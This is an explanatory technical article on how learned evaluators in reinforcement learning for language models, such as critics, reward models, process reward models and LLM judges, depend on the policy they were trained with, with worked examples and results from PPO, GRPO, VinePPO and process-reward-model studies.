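# When an evaluator's judgments depend on the policy it was trained with

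## What does it mean for a judgment to depend on the policy being judged?

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. The model acts and receives a score, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Developers of large language models use reinforcement learning after the initial training on text, at first to make the models helpful in conversation and more recently to make them better at mathematics, coding and long tasks. The model being trained is called the policy, meaning a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation.

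Sometimes a short program can score a policy's output by comparing the final answer with a known solution. Where no such program exists, developers train or prompt a second model to do the scoring. An evaluator is any learned model whose scores are used to train a policy or select among its outputs. Many evaluators are policy-dependent, meaning that their scores are right, or useful, only relative to one particular policy. Because training changes the policy, an accurate evaluator can become misleading even though the evaluator itself hasn't changed.

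### Policies, rewards and values

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) introduces the vocabulary with a thermostat. The state is the room's temperature, the action is switching the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 when the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. One possible policy is "heater on below 70°F, off above it." For a language model, the state is the prompt plus what the model has written so far, and the action is the next token (a word or part of one). The reward usually arrives once, at the end of the response.

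The return from a given moment is the sum of the rewards still to come, G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ shrinks distant rewards. Work on language models usually sets γ to 1. With a single reward at the end, the return is then simply that reward. A value function gives the expected return from a state s for a policy π:

V^π(s) = E[G | start from s, with π choosing every later action]

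A state has a value only relative to the policy that will act from it, and the superscript π in V^π denotes that policy. Most of the trouble comes from this dependence. The critic is the network that learns the value function V^π from experience.

The advantage of an action is how much better it is than what the policy would get on average from the same state. The formula is short for text because adding a token to a passage always produces the same longer passage. *Trust the Critic More* (Wen, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) writes it as A(s, a) = V(s·a) − V(s), where s·a is the text so far with a appended. A positive advantage means that the action raised the policy's expected result.

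### A half-finished proof

Suppose someone has written half of a mathematical proof, with no mistakes so far. A strong solver tries to finish it a hundred times and reaches a valid proof in ninety of them. A weak solver succeeds in thirty of a hundred attempts. If a valid proof earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0, the half-finished proof has a value of 0.9 for the strong solver and 0.3 for the weak one. Both values are correct, even though the half-finished proof is the same, because each measures how likely a particular solver is to complete it correctly.

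This difference affects training. Measured against the weak solver's own value of 0.3, completing the proof has an advantage of 0.7 and failing has an advantage of −0.3. Over many attempts these average to zero (0.3 × 0.7 − 0.7 × 0.3), as advantages should. If we mistakenly use the strong solver's value of 0.9, a success has an advantage of only 0.1, a failure has an advantage of −0.9, and the average is −0.6. The weak solver then appears to be constantly underperforming, even though it is doing as well as it usually does.

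The harm from a wrong value depends on how the value is used. If it is used only as a baseline, a number subtracted from the actual outcome, an error makes the updates noisier but doesn't change their average direction. This is a standard result, and Lambert gives the identity behind it. If the critic's estimate replaces the outcome, an error can move the policy in the wrong direction.

### Reward models, process reward models and judges

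A reward model scores a finished response, and it usually learns from comparisons: people look at two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. The standard training recipe uses the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns a difference in scores into a probability of preference. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses, then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

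where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Training minimizes −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which raises the probability that the formula gives to the choices people actually made. Scores of 2 and 1 give A a 73 percent chance of winning, and so do scores of 102 and 101. Only the gaps matter, and the network learns them from whichever pairs of responses the developers happened to collect.

A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of an unfinished solution, but researchers define the score in two ways. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), it is the probability that a step is correct, though a footnote says that other work uses the term for something closer to a value function. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) uses this second meaning, defining a step's quality as the probability that the solution so far leads to a correct final answer. For the half-finished proof, a model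 of step correctness should give every line full marks whichever policy continues it, while a model of eventual success should return 0.9 or 0.3, depending on the policy. In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that correctness is a property of the reasoning itself and should not vary with the policy, although commonly used automatic labels do.

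An LLM judge is a language model that developers prompt or train to grade the outputs of other models. The prompt that Lambert reproduces supplies a question and two answers, warns against favoring the longer answer or the one in a particular position, and asks for a short explanation followed by a verdict of A, B or a tie. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes setups in which such a judge supplies the reward directly during training, without a separate reward model.

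### From scores to updates

The basic update in this family of algorithms has two factors. One is the direction that moves the policy's parameters to make an action more likely. The other is a number that rates how good the action was. A positive number makes the action more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and zero changes nothing. The algorithms differ mainly in where they get the number.

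Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) gets it with the help of a critic. A standard PPO setup, as Besta and colleagues lay it out, holds four large models: the policy, a reward model, the critic, and a frozen copy of the starting policy. The copy is there to measure drift, usually as a KL divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another), for which the policy pays a penalty. In each round the policy writes a batch of responses, the reward model scores them, and the critic estimates a value at every token. The scores and values together yield an advantage A for each token. PPO then maximizes

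min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A),

where ρ is the token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the batch. The clipping removes any incentive to push ρ further once it has moved more than ε from 1 in the favored direction. That restrains the step from any one batch, but over thousands of batches the policy can still travel a long way.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) removes the critic. The policy answers the same prompt several times, and the advantage of each answer is its reward minus the group's average reward. The usual version then divides this difference by the group's standard deviation. If three of eight attempts are correct, the average is 0.375, so before that division each correct attempt gets 0.625 and each wrong one gets −0.375. The average is a rough estimate of the policy's value at the prompt, and the algorithm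 recomputes it from new outputs every time. The method is coarse because every token in a response receives the same advantage. Wen and colleagues give the example of a small calculation error at the end of a proof, which can penalize all the good reasoning before it.

GRPO and similar methods are now widely used for reasoning tasks, but critics are coming back into use. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *S3AC*, trained critics alongside models of up to 397 billion parameters. At that largest size, their method averaged 87.3 on five benchmarks, against 85.1 for a modern variant of GRPO. Their 35-billion-parameter run shows how a working critic behaves. Among failed responses longer than 20,000 tokens, all with the same final reward of −1, the mean advantage stayed near zero on prompts that were hard for the policy at that point in its training, and below −1 on easy ones. The critic had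 roughly predicted the failures on hard prompts, so they provided little new information.

Wen and colleagues rely on the critic more heavily. Once the critic has proved accurate on a problem, their algorithm cuts off most attempts after about 10,000 tokens and uses the critic's estimate in place of the outcome. Their method passed GRPO's best score on a set of olympiad-level proof problems with 2.5 times less computation for generating text. But because the estimate replaces the outcome, a wrong estimate does more than add noise.

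### Four routes to dependence

An evaluator can come to depend on a policy in at least four ways, and several of them can apply to the same evaluator.

1. The policy is part of the definition of the quantity. A value function estimates what one particular policy will achieve, and so does a process reward model with Monte Carlo labels, which come from letting some policy finish each partial solution many times and counting the successes. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, point out a common result: a strong solver produces the labels, a weaker one later relies on the scores, and the scores are systematically too high.

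2. The policy chose the training data. Even if the target has nothing to do with any policy, the network learns it only from outputs that some policy produced, and its scores on other outputs are extrapolation. Shen and colleagues found that samples from the initial policy give a critic little to learn from on long, correct answers, and Lambert describes reward-model scores becoming unpredictable when a policy's answers regularly hit the length limit and break off.

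3. The scores separate one policy's outputs but not another's. If all eight answers to a prompt get the same score, every GRPO advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt, a collapse that Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *V0*, describe for rewards that come out as all zeros or all ones. Every one of those scores may be correct.

4. The evaluator's labels or weights come from the policy. Some PPO critics start from the same checkpoint as the policy, according to Lambert, and the critic of Wen and colleagues is the policy network itself under a different prompt, trained in part on its own earlier estimates. An update to the policy then changes the evaluator as well, and an error that both share is hard to notice from inside the loop, which is one reason why Wen and colleagues still run about a quarter of the attempts on critic-scored problems to completion.

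### Why nothing signals the change

Textbooks write the value function as V^π, where π is the policy, but the network that estimates it takes only a piece of text and returns a number. Zhang and colleagues describe the policy in a conventional critic as "an implicit variable hidden within the value model's parameters". Given the half-finished proof, such a critic returns the same score whether the strong solver or the weak one is about to continue. To find out whether a score of 0.9 still holds, someone has to let the current policy finish the proof several times and count how often it succeeds.

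An exact answer checker's judgments don't depend on the policy, so it doesn't need to be refitted as the policy changes. If the answer to a problem is 42, a response that ends in 42 passes whether a strong model, a weak model or a student wrote it. The checker cannot score a partial solution, because there is no final answer to compare, and this is a large part of why critics and process reward models exist. If a policy fails every time, the checker's verdicts are still correct but can be useless for training that policy.

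Practitioners know that critics depend on the policy, and they plan for it. PPO refits the critic after every batch. Shen and colleagues train their critic at five times the policy's learning rate, with two passes over each batch for the critic and one for the policy, so that the critic can keep up. In robotics, *Value as Memory* (2026) warns that a critic trained on fixed or only occasionally refreshed data can become outdated as the robot's situations change between updates. Developers deliberately freeze reward models, however, to give the policy a stationary target, as Besta and colleagues explain. Freezing makes good sense if the score depends only on the text, but that is much less certain, because the reward model learned from responses that a policy wrote.

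## Why does a value function go wrong when its policy changes?

The value of an unfinished answer is an average over everything the policy might write next. The Bellman equation breaks this average into single steps. For a fixed policy π,

V^π(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) · [r(s, a) + γV^π(s′)],

where π(a|s) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in state s, r is the immediate reward, and s′ is the state that follows. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* calls equations of this kind consistency equations. For text with a single reward at the end and γ = 1, the value of a passage is the average value of its one-token extensions, each counted in proportion to how often the policy writes it.

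The policy appears in the equation twice. It sets the weights at the current step, and it determines V^π(s′), which depends on the weights at every later step. A critic can therefore be wrong about a passage even where the policy's next-token probabilities haven't changed, because the policy now finishes the passage differently.

Small changes in the policy also compound over many steps. Suppose a solution needs ten more steps, each a single token, and the policy gets each one right with probability 0.90. The value, here the chance of finishing correctly, is 0.90¹⁰, or about 0.35. If one update raises the per-step probability to 0.92, the value rises to 0.43. PPO's clipping would allow this update with the common setting ε = 0.2, because the ratios for a right step (0.92/0.90) and a wrong one (0.08/0.10) both stay within the permitted range. If further updates raise the per-step probability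 to 0.95, the value reaches 0.60.

Training the critic longer on the old responses doesn't help, because those responses train it toward the old policy's solution of the equation. A critic that sees only the text can give each passage only one score. V0, parameter-based value functions and the generative critic of *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) are different attempts to get around that limit.

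### What old advantages are still good for

An outdated critic can still be informative. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved an identity that textbooks now call the performance difference lemma. The lecture note *Performance Difference Lemma* includes a version for tasks with a limited number of steps. If J(π) is the expected return of a policy from the start, then for an old policy π and a new policy π′

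J(π′) − J(π) = Σₜ E[A^π(sₜ, aₜ)], with states and actions drawn from π′.

The proof adds and subtracts the old policy's value of the current state at every step the new policy takes through a task. The intermediate values cancel in pairs, leaving the new policy's return minus the old policy's value of the starting state.

So if the old advantages are exact, their sum equals the new policy's gain, and computing it doesn't require a new critic. But the sum is over states that the new policy visits, and the old critic learned from states that the old policy visited.

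Kakade and Langford worked out how far an algorithm can safely move before this matters. Their update follows the current policy most of the time and a candidate policy with probability α. Let 𝔸 be the candidate's average advantage over the states that the current policy visits, and let ε here be the largest average advantage, positive or negative, that the candidate has in any one state. The gain is then at least

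α/(1 − γ) · [𝔸 − 2αγε/(1 − γ(1 − α))].

For small α, the predicted gain grows in proportion to α, while the penalty for drifting into different states grows roughly with α². A small enough step therefore always improves the policy when 𝔸 is positive, but the step may have to be very small. Their recommended step is α = (1 − γ)𝔸/4R, where R is the largest possible reward. With R = 1, γ = 0.99 and 𝔸 = 0.1, the new policy follows the candidate about once in 4,000 actions. Language-model training changes the policy much faster than that, without the guarantee of improvement.

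### An advantage that changes sign

A policy chooses between two actions, a and b, with equal probability. Action b ends the task and always gives a reward of 0.5. Action a leads to one more choice, where a good continuation gives a reward of 1 and a bad one gives 0. The old policy picks the good continuation 20 percent of the time, so the value of a is 0.2 under that policy. The new policy has learned to pick it 80 percent of the time, so the value of a is now 0.8.

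Under the old policy, the starting value is (0.2 + 0.5)/2 = 0.35, and the advantage of *a* is 0.2 − 0.35 = −0.15. Under the new policy, the starting value is 0.65, and the advantage of *a* is +0.15. The rewards and the probability of choosing *a* are the same in both cases. A critic trained under the old policy still estimates the advantage of *a* as −0.15, so an update that relies on it makes *a* less likely, even though *a* is now the better action.

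The lemma still holds here. The old advantages correctly account for the total improvement, even though they are the wrong guide to the next update at the first choice. Under the new policy, the old advantages at the first choice average zero (half of −0.15 plus half of +0.15). After a, the good continuation has an old advantage of 0.8 and the bad one −0.2, which average 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.6 under the new policy. The new policy reaches this second choice half the time, so it contributes 0.3, which equals the rise from 0.35 to 0.65.

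### Subtracting the critic's value, or relying on it

A baseline leaves the average update unchanged because, for any b(s) that ignores the chosen action,

Σₐ π(a|s) ∇log π(a|s) · b(s) = b(s) ∇Σₐ π(a|s) = b(s) ∇1 = 0.

The probabilities always sum to 1, so the baseline's contribution cancels however wrong the baseline is, as long as the actions come from the current policy.

The table shows this for the example. "Push toward a" is the average gradient for a parameter that controls how strongly the policy prefers a over b, and the last column is the variance of that gradient when it is estimated from a single attempt.

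| Estimate of the advantage | a, on average | b | Push toward a | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome alone | 0.80 | 0.50 | +0.075 | 0.126 |
| Outcome minus current value (0.65) | 0.15 | −0.15 | +0.075 | 0.020 |
| Outcome minus old value (0.35) | 0.45 | 0.15 | +0.075 | 0.043 |
| Old critic's prediction after a, minus old value | −0.15 | 0.15 | −0.075 | 0 |

Using the old value as a baseline roughly doubles the variance compared with using the current one, but is still much better than using no baseline. When the old prediction replaces the outcome, the push has the same size but the opposite direction. It also has no variance, so every attempt gives the same wrong result and collecting more data doesn't reveal the problem.

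Using a prediction in place of later rewards is called bootstrapping, and PPO usually does some of it. Generalized Advantage Estimation (GAE), the standard method, starts from the one-step surprise δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ) and adds up the later surprises with shrinking weights:

Âₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

With γ = λ = 1, the critic's intermediate values cancel and the estimate is the outcome minus V(sₜ), which serves only as a baseline. With λ = 0, only the one-step difference remains. In the two-action example, the push toward a is 0.25 × (0.6λ − 0.3), so it has the wrong sign when λ is below 0.5.

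Setting λ = 0.95 would do almost no harm in that example, because the task has only two steps. In a long answer, though, the real outcome has a weight of only 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 percent, in the estimate for a token 100 positions before the end, and nearly everything else in that estimate comes from the critic. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) argue in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* that an arbitrary value function adds no bias to the policy gradient even when λ is below 1. But their derivation removes only the subtracted V(sₜ). The critic's later predictions remain in the partial returns, so the claim is guaranteed to hold only at λ = 1.

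### Learning from someone else's experience

Off-policy Q-learning relies most heavily on predictions. The network estimates a value Q(s, a) for every action a in state s, and the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate. The training target is the reward plus the network's highest estimate for the next state. The data can come from older versions of the policy or from another agent.

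Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested how well one agent learns from another's play. They trained pairs of agents on 57 Atari games, giving both agents in a pair the same architecture but different random starting weights. Only the active agent chose actions, and the passive agent trained on the same batches of data in the same order. The passive agents generally failed to learn games that the active ones learned well, and after training the two agents' preferred moves differed in over 75 percent of states on average.

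A second version of the experiment is closer to the problem of an aging critic. The researchers trained an agent, froze one copy, and let another copy keep learning from the frozen copy's play. Both copies started with the same weights, so the data came from exactly the policy the learner began with. In all but the easiest games, the learner's performance fell quickly.

Bootstrapping amplifies the problem but is not its root cause. When Ostrovski and colleagues gave the passive agent the active agent's targets, its overestimated values disappeared, but most of the performance gap remained. In the frozen-copy version, learning from actual returns instead of bootstrapping led to the same collapse. Their explanation is that the network fits the actions in the data but extrapolates badly to actions the active agent rarely takes. Once the network overestimates one of those actions, the passive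 agent starts choosing it. More updates on the same data made things worse. Letting the passive agent generate 10 to 20 percent of its own data helped substantially, and an even mixture closed the gap.

PPO for language models avoids the worst of this because it keeps collecting new responses and doesn't simply pick the token with the highest predicted value. The frozen-copy test still shows the risk of judging a critic by its error on the data it learned from, since that error was low while the resulting play was terrible.

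### Why the critic should learn faster than the policy

Vijay Konda and John Tsitsiklis gave the classic analysis of actor–critic algorithms around 2000 ("actor" is another word for policy). Their convergence proof requires the actor's step size to shrink toward zero relative to the critic's. The critic can then get close to the current policy's value function before the policy changes much.

Suppose each policy update shifts the true value by d, and the critic then closes a fraction k of the gap between its estimate and the true value. The gap settles at d(1 − k)/k. That is d when the critic closes half the gap each time, and 9d when it closes a tenth. Slowing the policy, which lowers d, can shrink the gap as much as improving the critic, which raises k.

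Practice follows the theory only loosely. Yuan and colleagues gave the critic twice the policy's learning rate, less than half the ratio that Shen and colleagues used. The most direct test of a head start for the critic is in *EVPO* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026). On two grid-world puzzles, Sokoban and FrozenLake, they trained the critic alone for 200 steps before letting the policy change. The policy then learned faster and more steadily.

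There is also some evidence that an estimator can stay accurate as its policy changes. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) describes an estimator that reads the policy's internal activations and updates during training. Every 40 steps, the paper compares the estimator's predictions with the average result of eight fresh responses per prompt. Neither the error nor the correlation got worse as the policy improved. However, predicting how often a policy solves a problem is easier than tracking its chances of success through every step of a solution.

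### How accurate are the critics of language models?

*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) measured the true values for DeepSeekMath, a 7-billion-parameter model, on competition mathematics by sampling 256 continuations from each reasoning step and recording how often they succeeded. It then compared these success rates with the predictions of a carefully tuned PPO critic. The share of predictions within 0.05 of the measured value started low and rose to about 65 percent. The critic often rated nearly hopeless positions as good and good positions as nearly hopeless.

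They also sampled five possible next steps from the same point and checked whether the critic gave its highest value to the best one. The critic did little better than chance for most of training. Yet it looked good on the usual diagnostic, explained variance, which is the share of variation in outcomes that its predictions account for. Its explained variance was between 0.7 and 0.9.

These findings are compatible, because a critic can explain a lot of variance just by distinguishing easy problems from hard ones. If the policy solves half of the problems 90 percent of the time and the other half 10 percent of the time, a critic that predicts only each problem's average success rate has an explained variance of 0.64, even though it can't distinguish good steps from bad ones within a solution.

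*TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that much of the trouble isn't staleness. It tested whether a PPO critic for an 8-billion-parameter model correctly predicted if the chance of success rose or fell between points in a response, with the chance estimated from 128 continuations at each point. Accuracy was 50.34 percent at the first checkpoint and 45.91 percent at the last. In one response, the policy wrongly claimed that x = 0 was the only solution, and its chance of success fell by 0.992, but the critic predicted a rise of 0.036.

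Changes in the policy may explain why the critic's score fell by about four points during training, but a critic scored close to chance even when the policy didn't change. Wang and colleagues trained one with the policy frozen, and it scored 50.51 percent. Excluding the noisier comparisons raised this only to 51.19 percent.

A likely reason is that every token in a response gets the same training label, the final outcome, so the critic has to learn from many separate responses which step made the difference. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) calls the result "value flattening", where the critic's predictions stay comparatively flat while the true chance of success jumps within a response. It traces part of the effect to applying the squared-error loss at every token, which implicitly penalizes variation.

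Wang and colleagues changed the critic's structure instead of its data. Their critic outputs a change at each token, adds up the changes, and converts the running total into a probability. With a frozen policy, this raised accuracy modestly, to 52.71 percent. In full training runs, however, the average over seven mathematics tests rose from 34.6 to 41.6 for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 37.5 to 45.9 for an 8-billion-parameter one. The new critic also beat the standard one at λ = 1, where a better critic can help only by reducing noise, so noise alone can evidently hurt training.

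### A critic that starts out wrong

Yuan and colleagues studied a case in which the critic is biased before the policy has changed. Developers often start the critic from a reward model, since both networks read a response and return a number. But a reward model learns to score finished responses. When it scores a partial response, it tends to give a lower score the earlier the text breaks off, because more is missing.

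With λ = 0.95, that error feeds directly into the advantages. The critic's value rises as the response gets longer, so each step looks like a small improvement, and these improvements add up to positive advantages for early tokens. In the paper's experiments with a 32-billion-parameter model, the policy began writing shorter and shorter answers, lost the long reasoning it had learned earlier, and got worse at mathematics, even though the reward came from a rule-based answer checker that did not favor short answers.

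Their remedy is to first train the critic on responses from the frozen starting policy, using real outcomes. Then, during reinforcement learning, they use λ = 1 to train the critic and a lower λ for the policy's advantages. On problems from the AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, ordinary PPO scored 5.6 percent, and PPO with only the pretrained critic scored 29.4. With both changes, PPO scored 41.9, compared with 35.8 for GRPO.

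Preparing the critic for longer didn't always help. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, the score was 20.6 with a critic prepared for 50 steps, 30.1 with one prepared for 100, and 25.1 with one prepared for 150. Yuan and colleagues suggest the drop at 150 may have been due to overfitting. Setting the policy's λ to 1, which is unbiased, gave a score of 29.4, while 0.99 gave 41.9 and 0.95 gave 41.3. Once the critic was reasonably good, the benefit of less noise outweighed the harm from a little bias.

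### When to ignore the critic

Pan and colleagues looked for a way to tell, during training, whether the critic is helping. They consider the pure-baseline case, λ = 1, and compare the critic with the average outcome of the batch. Let C be the variance of the critic's errors, S the variance of the true values between states, and N the noise from the policy's own random choices. Then

explained variance = 1 − Var(G − V)/Var(G) = (S − C)/(S + N).

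The advantages have a variance of N + C when the critic is the baseline and N + S when the batch average is. The critic is therefore the better baseline exactly when explained variance is positive. Their method, EVPO, computes explained variance for each group of responses to the same prompt and uses the critic if it is above zero, or the group's average otherwise.

| Success rate | PPO | GRPO | EVPO |
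|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 0.314 | 0.156 | 0.604 |
| FrozenLake | 0.611 | 0.234 | 0.684 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 0.252 | 0.143 | 0.303 |
| Competition mathematics | 0.373 | 0.379 | 0.416 |

In Sokoban, explained variance stayed low for about the first 150 steps, while the policy's learning was unstable. Thresholds of ±0.1 and ±0.2 did worse than a threshold of zero. Critics didn't improve steadily in every task. On FrozenLake, the algorithm began rejecting the critic more often around step 80, when the policy had stopped making progress.

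Computing explained variance among responses to the same prompt keeps a critic from scoring well just by recognizing easy problems. But explained variance measures only spread, so it doesn't change if the policy improves and the critic's predictions all become 0.3 too low. At λ = 1, that error doesn't bias the direction of the update. But an algorithm that bootstraps uses the critic's predictions in place of outcomes, and a positive explained variance doesn't guarantee that this is safe.

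### The case for dropping the critic

GRPO avoids staleness by computing its baseline afresh as the average reward of each group of answers, so the baseline changes along with the policy. The average is only as current as those answers. Besta and colleagues describe asynchronous systems that keep generating text while the policy trains, and in these systems the average can also lag by a few updates.

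Removing the critic also greatly reduces the computation and memory needed for training. Besta and colleagues note that a critic doubles the training computation, and Kazemnejad and colleagues put the memory for a 7-billion-parameter critic and its optimizer at 112 gigabytes. Removing the critic therefore looks attractive if its value estimates barely distinguish good steps from bad ones.

GRPO needs many samples to estimate a prompt's success rate precisely. With eight answers and a true success rate of 0.5, the group average has a standard error of about 0.18, and halving that error takes four times as many complete answers. GRPO must make this estimate again for every prompt in every round, whereas a critic carries over what it learned from earlier prompts.

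Credit assignment is also less precise, because the baseline estimates the chance of success only at the start of the response. Suppose a policy solves a problem 30 percent of the time, and in one attempt it produces an idea that raises its chance of success to 90 percent, then finishes correctly. An accurate critic would credit the idea with 0.6 and the rest of the solution with 0.1. Under GRPO, before any rescaling, every token gets 0.7, including the routine algebra at the end.

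VinePPO drops the value network and instead estimates the value at each reasoning step by sampling nine continuations from there with the current policy. This made each training iteration up to twice as slow for the 7-billion-parameter model and up to five times as slow for the 1.1-billion-parameter model. But each update was more useful, so Kazemnejad and colleagues still matched PPO's best accuracy faster overall, by a factor of about 1.5 for the larger model and 3 for the smaller.

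Whether dropping the critic helps depends on the task and the critic. In the mathematics experiments of Wang and colleagues, GRPO scored slightly higher than PPO with a standard critic at both model sizes (35.4 against 34.6, and 38.5 against 37.5), but clearly lower than PPO with the improved critic. On the puzzles and the shopping task, where a policy acts over many turns, Pan and colleagues found that even an ordinary critic was much better than none.

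## Do process reward models grade the step or the solver?

VinePPO samples afresh at every reasoning step, which is accurate but takes a lot of compute. Developers of process reward models often sample only once, in advance, and usually with a different policy. They then train a network to predict the results, so scoring a new step takes a single pass through the network.

### How Monte Carlo labels are made

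In *Math-Shepherd* (2023), Peiyi Wang, Lei Li and colleagues set out the basic method for labeling steps. Each example is a math problem with a known answer and a step-by-step solution written by a model. After each step, another model, called the completer, finishes the solution eight times. The step's soft label is the share of those attempts that reach the right answer. Its hard label is 1 if at least one attempt does, and 0 otherwise.

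A network trained on soft labels learns the completer's value function. For a label y and a score r, the usual loss is −[y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r)], and its average is lowest when r equals the average label. The average label is the completer's chance of success from this step, which for the half-finished proof is 0.9 with the strong solver as completer and 0.3 with the weak one.

Hard labels also depend on the number of attempts. If the completer succeeds with probability q, at least one of N attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)^N. With eight attempts, that probability is 0.57 when q is 0.1 and 0.94 when q is 0.3. A step from which the completer succeeds only one time in ten therefore counts as good more often than not.

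Peiyi Wang and colleagues trained their model on hard labels, which they checked by grading 160 steps from grade-school problems by hand. With four attempts per step, the hard labels from a 70-billion-parameter completer were right for 86 percent of the steps, but accuracy fell with more attempts. Larger completers produced better labels, and a completer that hadn't trained on the test questions produced markedly worse ones. Wang and colleagues concluded that a completer should train on the questions beforehand. That may help it recognize good steps, but it also moves the labels further from the success rate of a policy that hasn't trained on the problem.

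Training a 7-billion-parameter model with the method, using PPO with a reward after every step, raised its accuracy from 77.9 to 84.1 percent on grade-school problems and from 28.6 to 33.0 percent on competition problems.

### What human labels measure instead

A human rater usually judges whether the step itself is right, regardless of who finishes the solution. Xie and colleagues compared hard labels from seven completers with the human labels in PRM800K, a public collection of graded solution steps. The two agreed only 61 to 67 percent of the time. The hard labels' F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, ranged from 0.521 to 0.698.

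The best F1 came from a 1.5-billion-parameter math model, while a 32-billion-parameter general-purpose model scored 0.549. Peiyi Wang and colleagues had found the opposite, that larger completers did better. Self-correction may explain part of the difference. A completer that notices and repairs an earlier mistake reaches the right answer, so the mistaken step gets a good label.

Xie and colleagues therefore had a language model read each successful continuation and discount those that explicitly corrected the step being graded. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, F1 rose to between 0.680 and 0.731. The gap in F1 between the best and worst completers shrank from 0.177 to 0.051, which suggests much of their disagreement came from differences in self-correction.

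The filter also changed what the trained models rewarded. In one solution, a step treated 481 (13 × 37) as prime. A process reward model trained on unfiltered labels scored that step 88.9 out of 100, and one trained on filtered labels scored it 42.6. The filter can't directly fix the opposite error, where a correct step gets a bad label because the completer fails later. To correct those labels, Xie and colleagues retrained the model several times, replacing a label with the model's own score whenever the two differed by more than a threshold. On ProcessBench, a test of finding errors in math solutions, average F1 rose from 30.4 with unfiltered labels to 44.3 with filtering and 57.4 with both filtering and label replacement.

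A model can score low on that test and still predict success well. If a capable solver will probably repair a wrong step, the chance of success after that step is high. Finding errors requires knowing whether the step is correct, while deciding whether to continue an attempt requires knowing how likely the solver that will continue it is to succeed.

Human labels also depend partly on a policy, because a model wrote the steps that people graded. In PRM800K, that model was GPT-4. Peiyi Wang and colleagues found that a reward model trained on their automatic labels judged a LLaMA model's competition-math solutions better than one trained on PRM800K. They attribute this to differences between GPT-4's and the LLaMA model's outputs and to having four times as much data, but the comparison doesn't separate these explanations.

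### Two sources of error

Qiao and colleagues split the error of a process reward model into two parts. Let r(c) be its score for a partial solution c. Let q^μ(c) be the success rate of the labeling policy μ, and q^π(c) that of the deployed policy π, whose solutions the model is scoring. Then

r(c) − q^π(c) = [r(c) − q^μ(c)] + [q^μ(c) − q^π(c)].

The formula subtracts and adds q^μ(c). The first bracket is the model's error, measured against the policy that produced its labels. The second is the policy gap. The numbers for the half-finished proof might be as follows.

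| Labeling policy | Deployed policy | Score | Own error | Policy gap | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Strong | 0.86 | −0.04 | 0 | −0.04 |
| Strong | Weak | 0.86 | −0.04 | +0.60 | +0.56 |
| Weak | Strong | 0.35 | +0.05 | −0.60 | −0.55 |

More data and longer training can reduce only the model's own error. If the labeling policy also labeled the held-out test set, testing on it won't reveal the remaining error. A model could have an error of 0.04 on that test and 0.56 in use.

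Qiao and colleagues looked for errors from both the policy gap and unfamiliar problems in a process reward model for problems with images. When they removed the policy gap by using training and test labels from the same source, the model's errors on familiar problems were centered on zero. Its errors were much larger on a geometry dataset held out of training.

The next test used a weak policy with 2 billion parameters. It continued each partial solution 16 times, and a larger language model checked the results against the known answers. The reward model's scores were too high on average on familiar problems, and even more so on a new benchmark. The result on familiar problems is clearer evidence of a policy gap, because the reward model's own error probably also grew on the new benchmark.

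### Overestimated success rates in six policies

In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) tested a leading open process reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, on solutions by six policies. The policies attempted the 500 competition problems in MATH500 and 60 harder problems from the AIME. The researchers estimated each policy's true success rate by sampling eight continuations from every step.

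They also developed a correction. For each policy, they collected success rates on 500 other problems and fine-tuned the process reward model to predict quantiles of the success rate instead of a single number. If p is the measured rate and r the prediction for quantile β, the loss is

β · max(0, p − r) + (1 − β) · max(0, r − p).

For β = 0.1, training penalizes an overestimate nine times as much as an underestimate of the same size, so the model learns a conservative estimate that the true success rate should exceed about 90 percent of the time. For β = 0.5, it learns the median, which Park and colleagues used to measure accuracy. The errors below are mean squared differences between the predicted and measured success rates.

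| Policy | MATH500 solved in one attempt | MATH500 error, before → after | AIME error, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 23% | 0.241 → 0.069 | 0.194 → 0.003 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47% | 0.205 → 0.121 | 0.227 → 0.041 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 67% | 0.161 → 0.089 | 0.385 → 0.078 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 70% | 0.154 → 0.127 | 0.330 → 0.073 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 76% | 0.148 → 0.083 | 0.414 → 0.069 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 80% | 0.101 → 0.082 | 0.289 → 0.072 |

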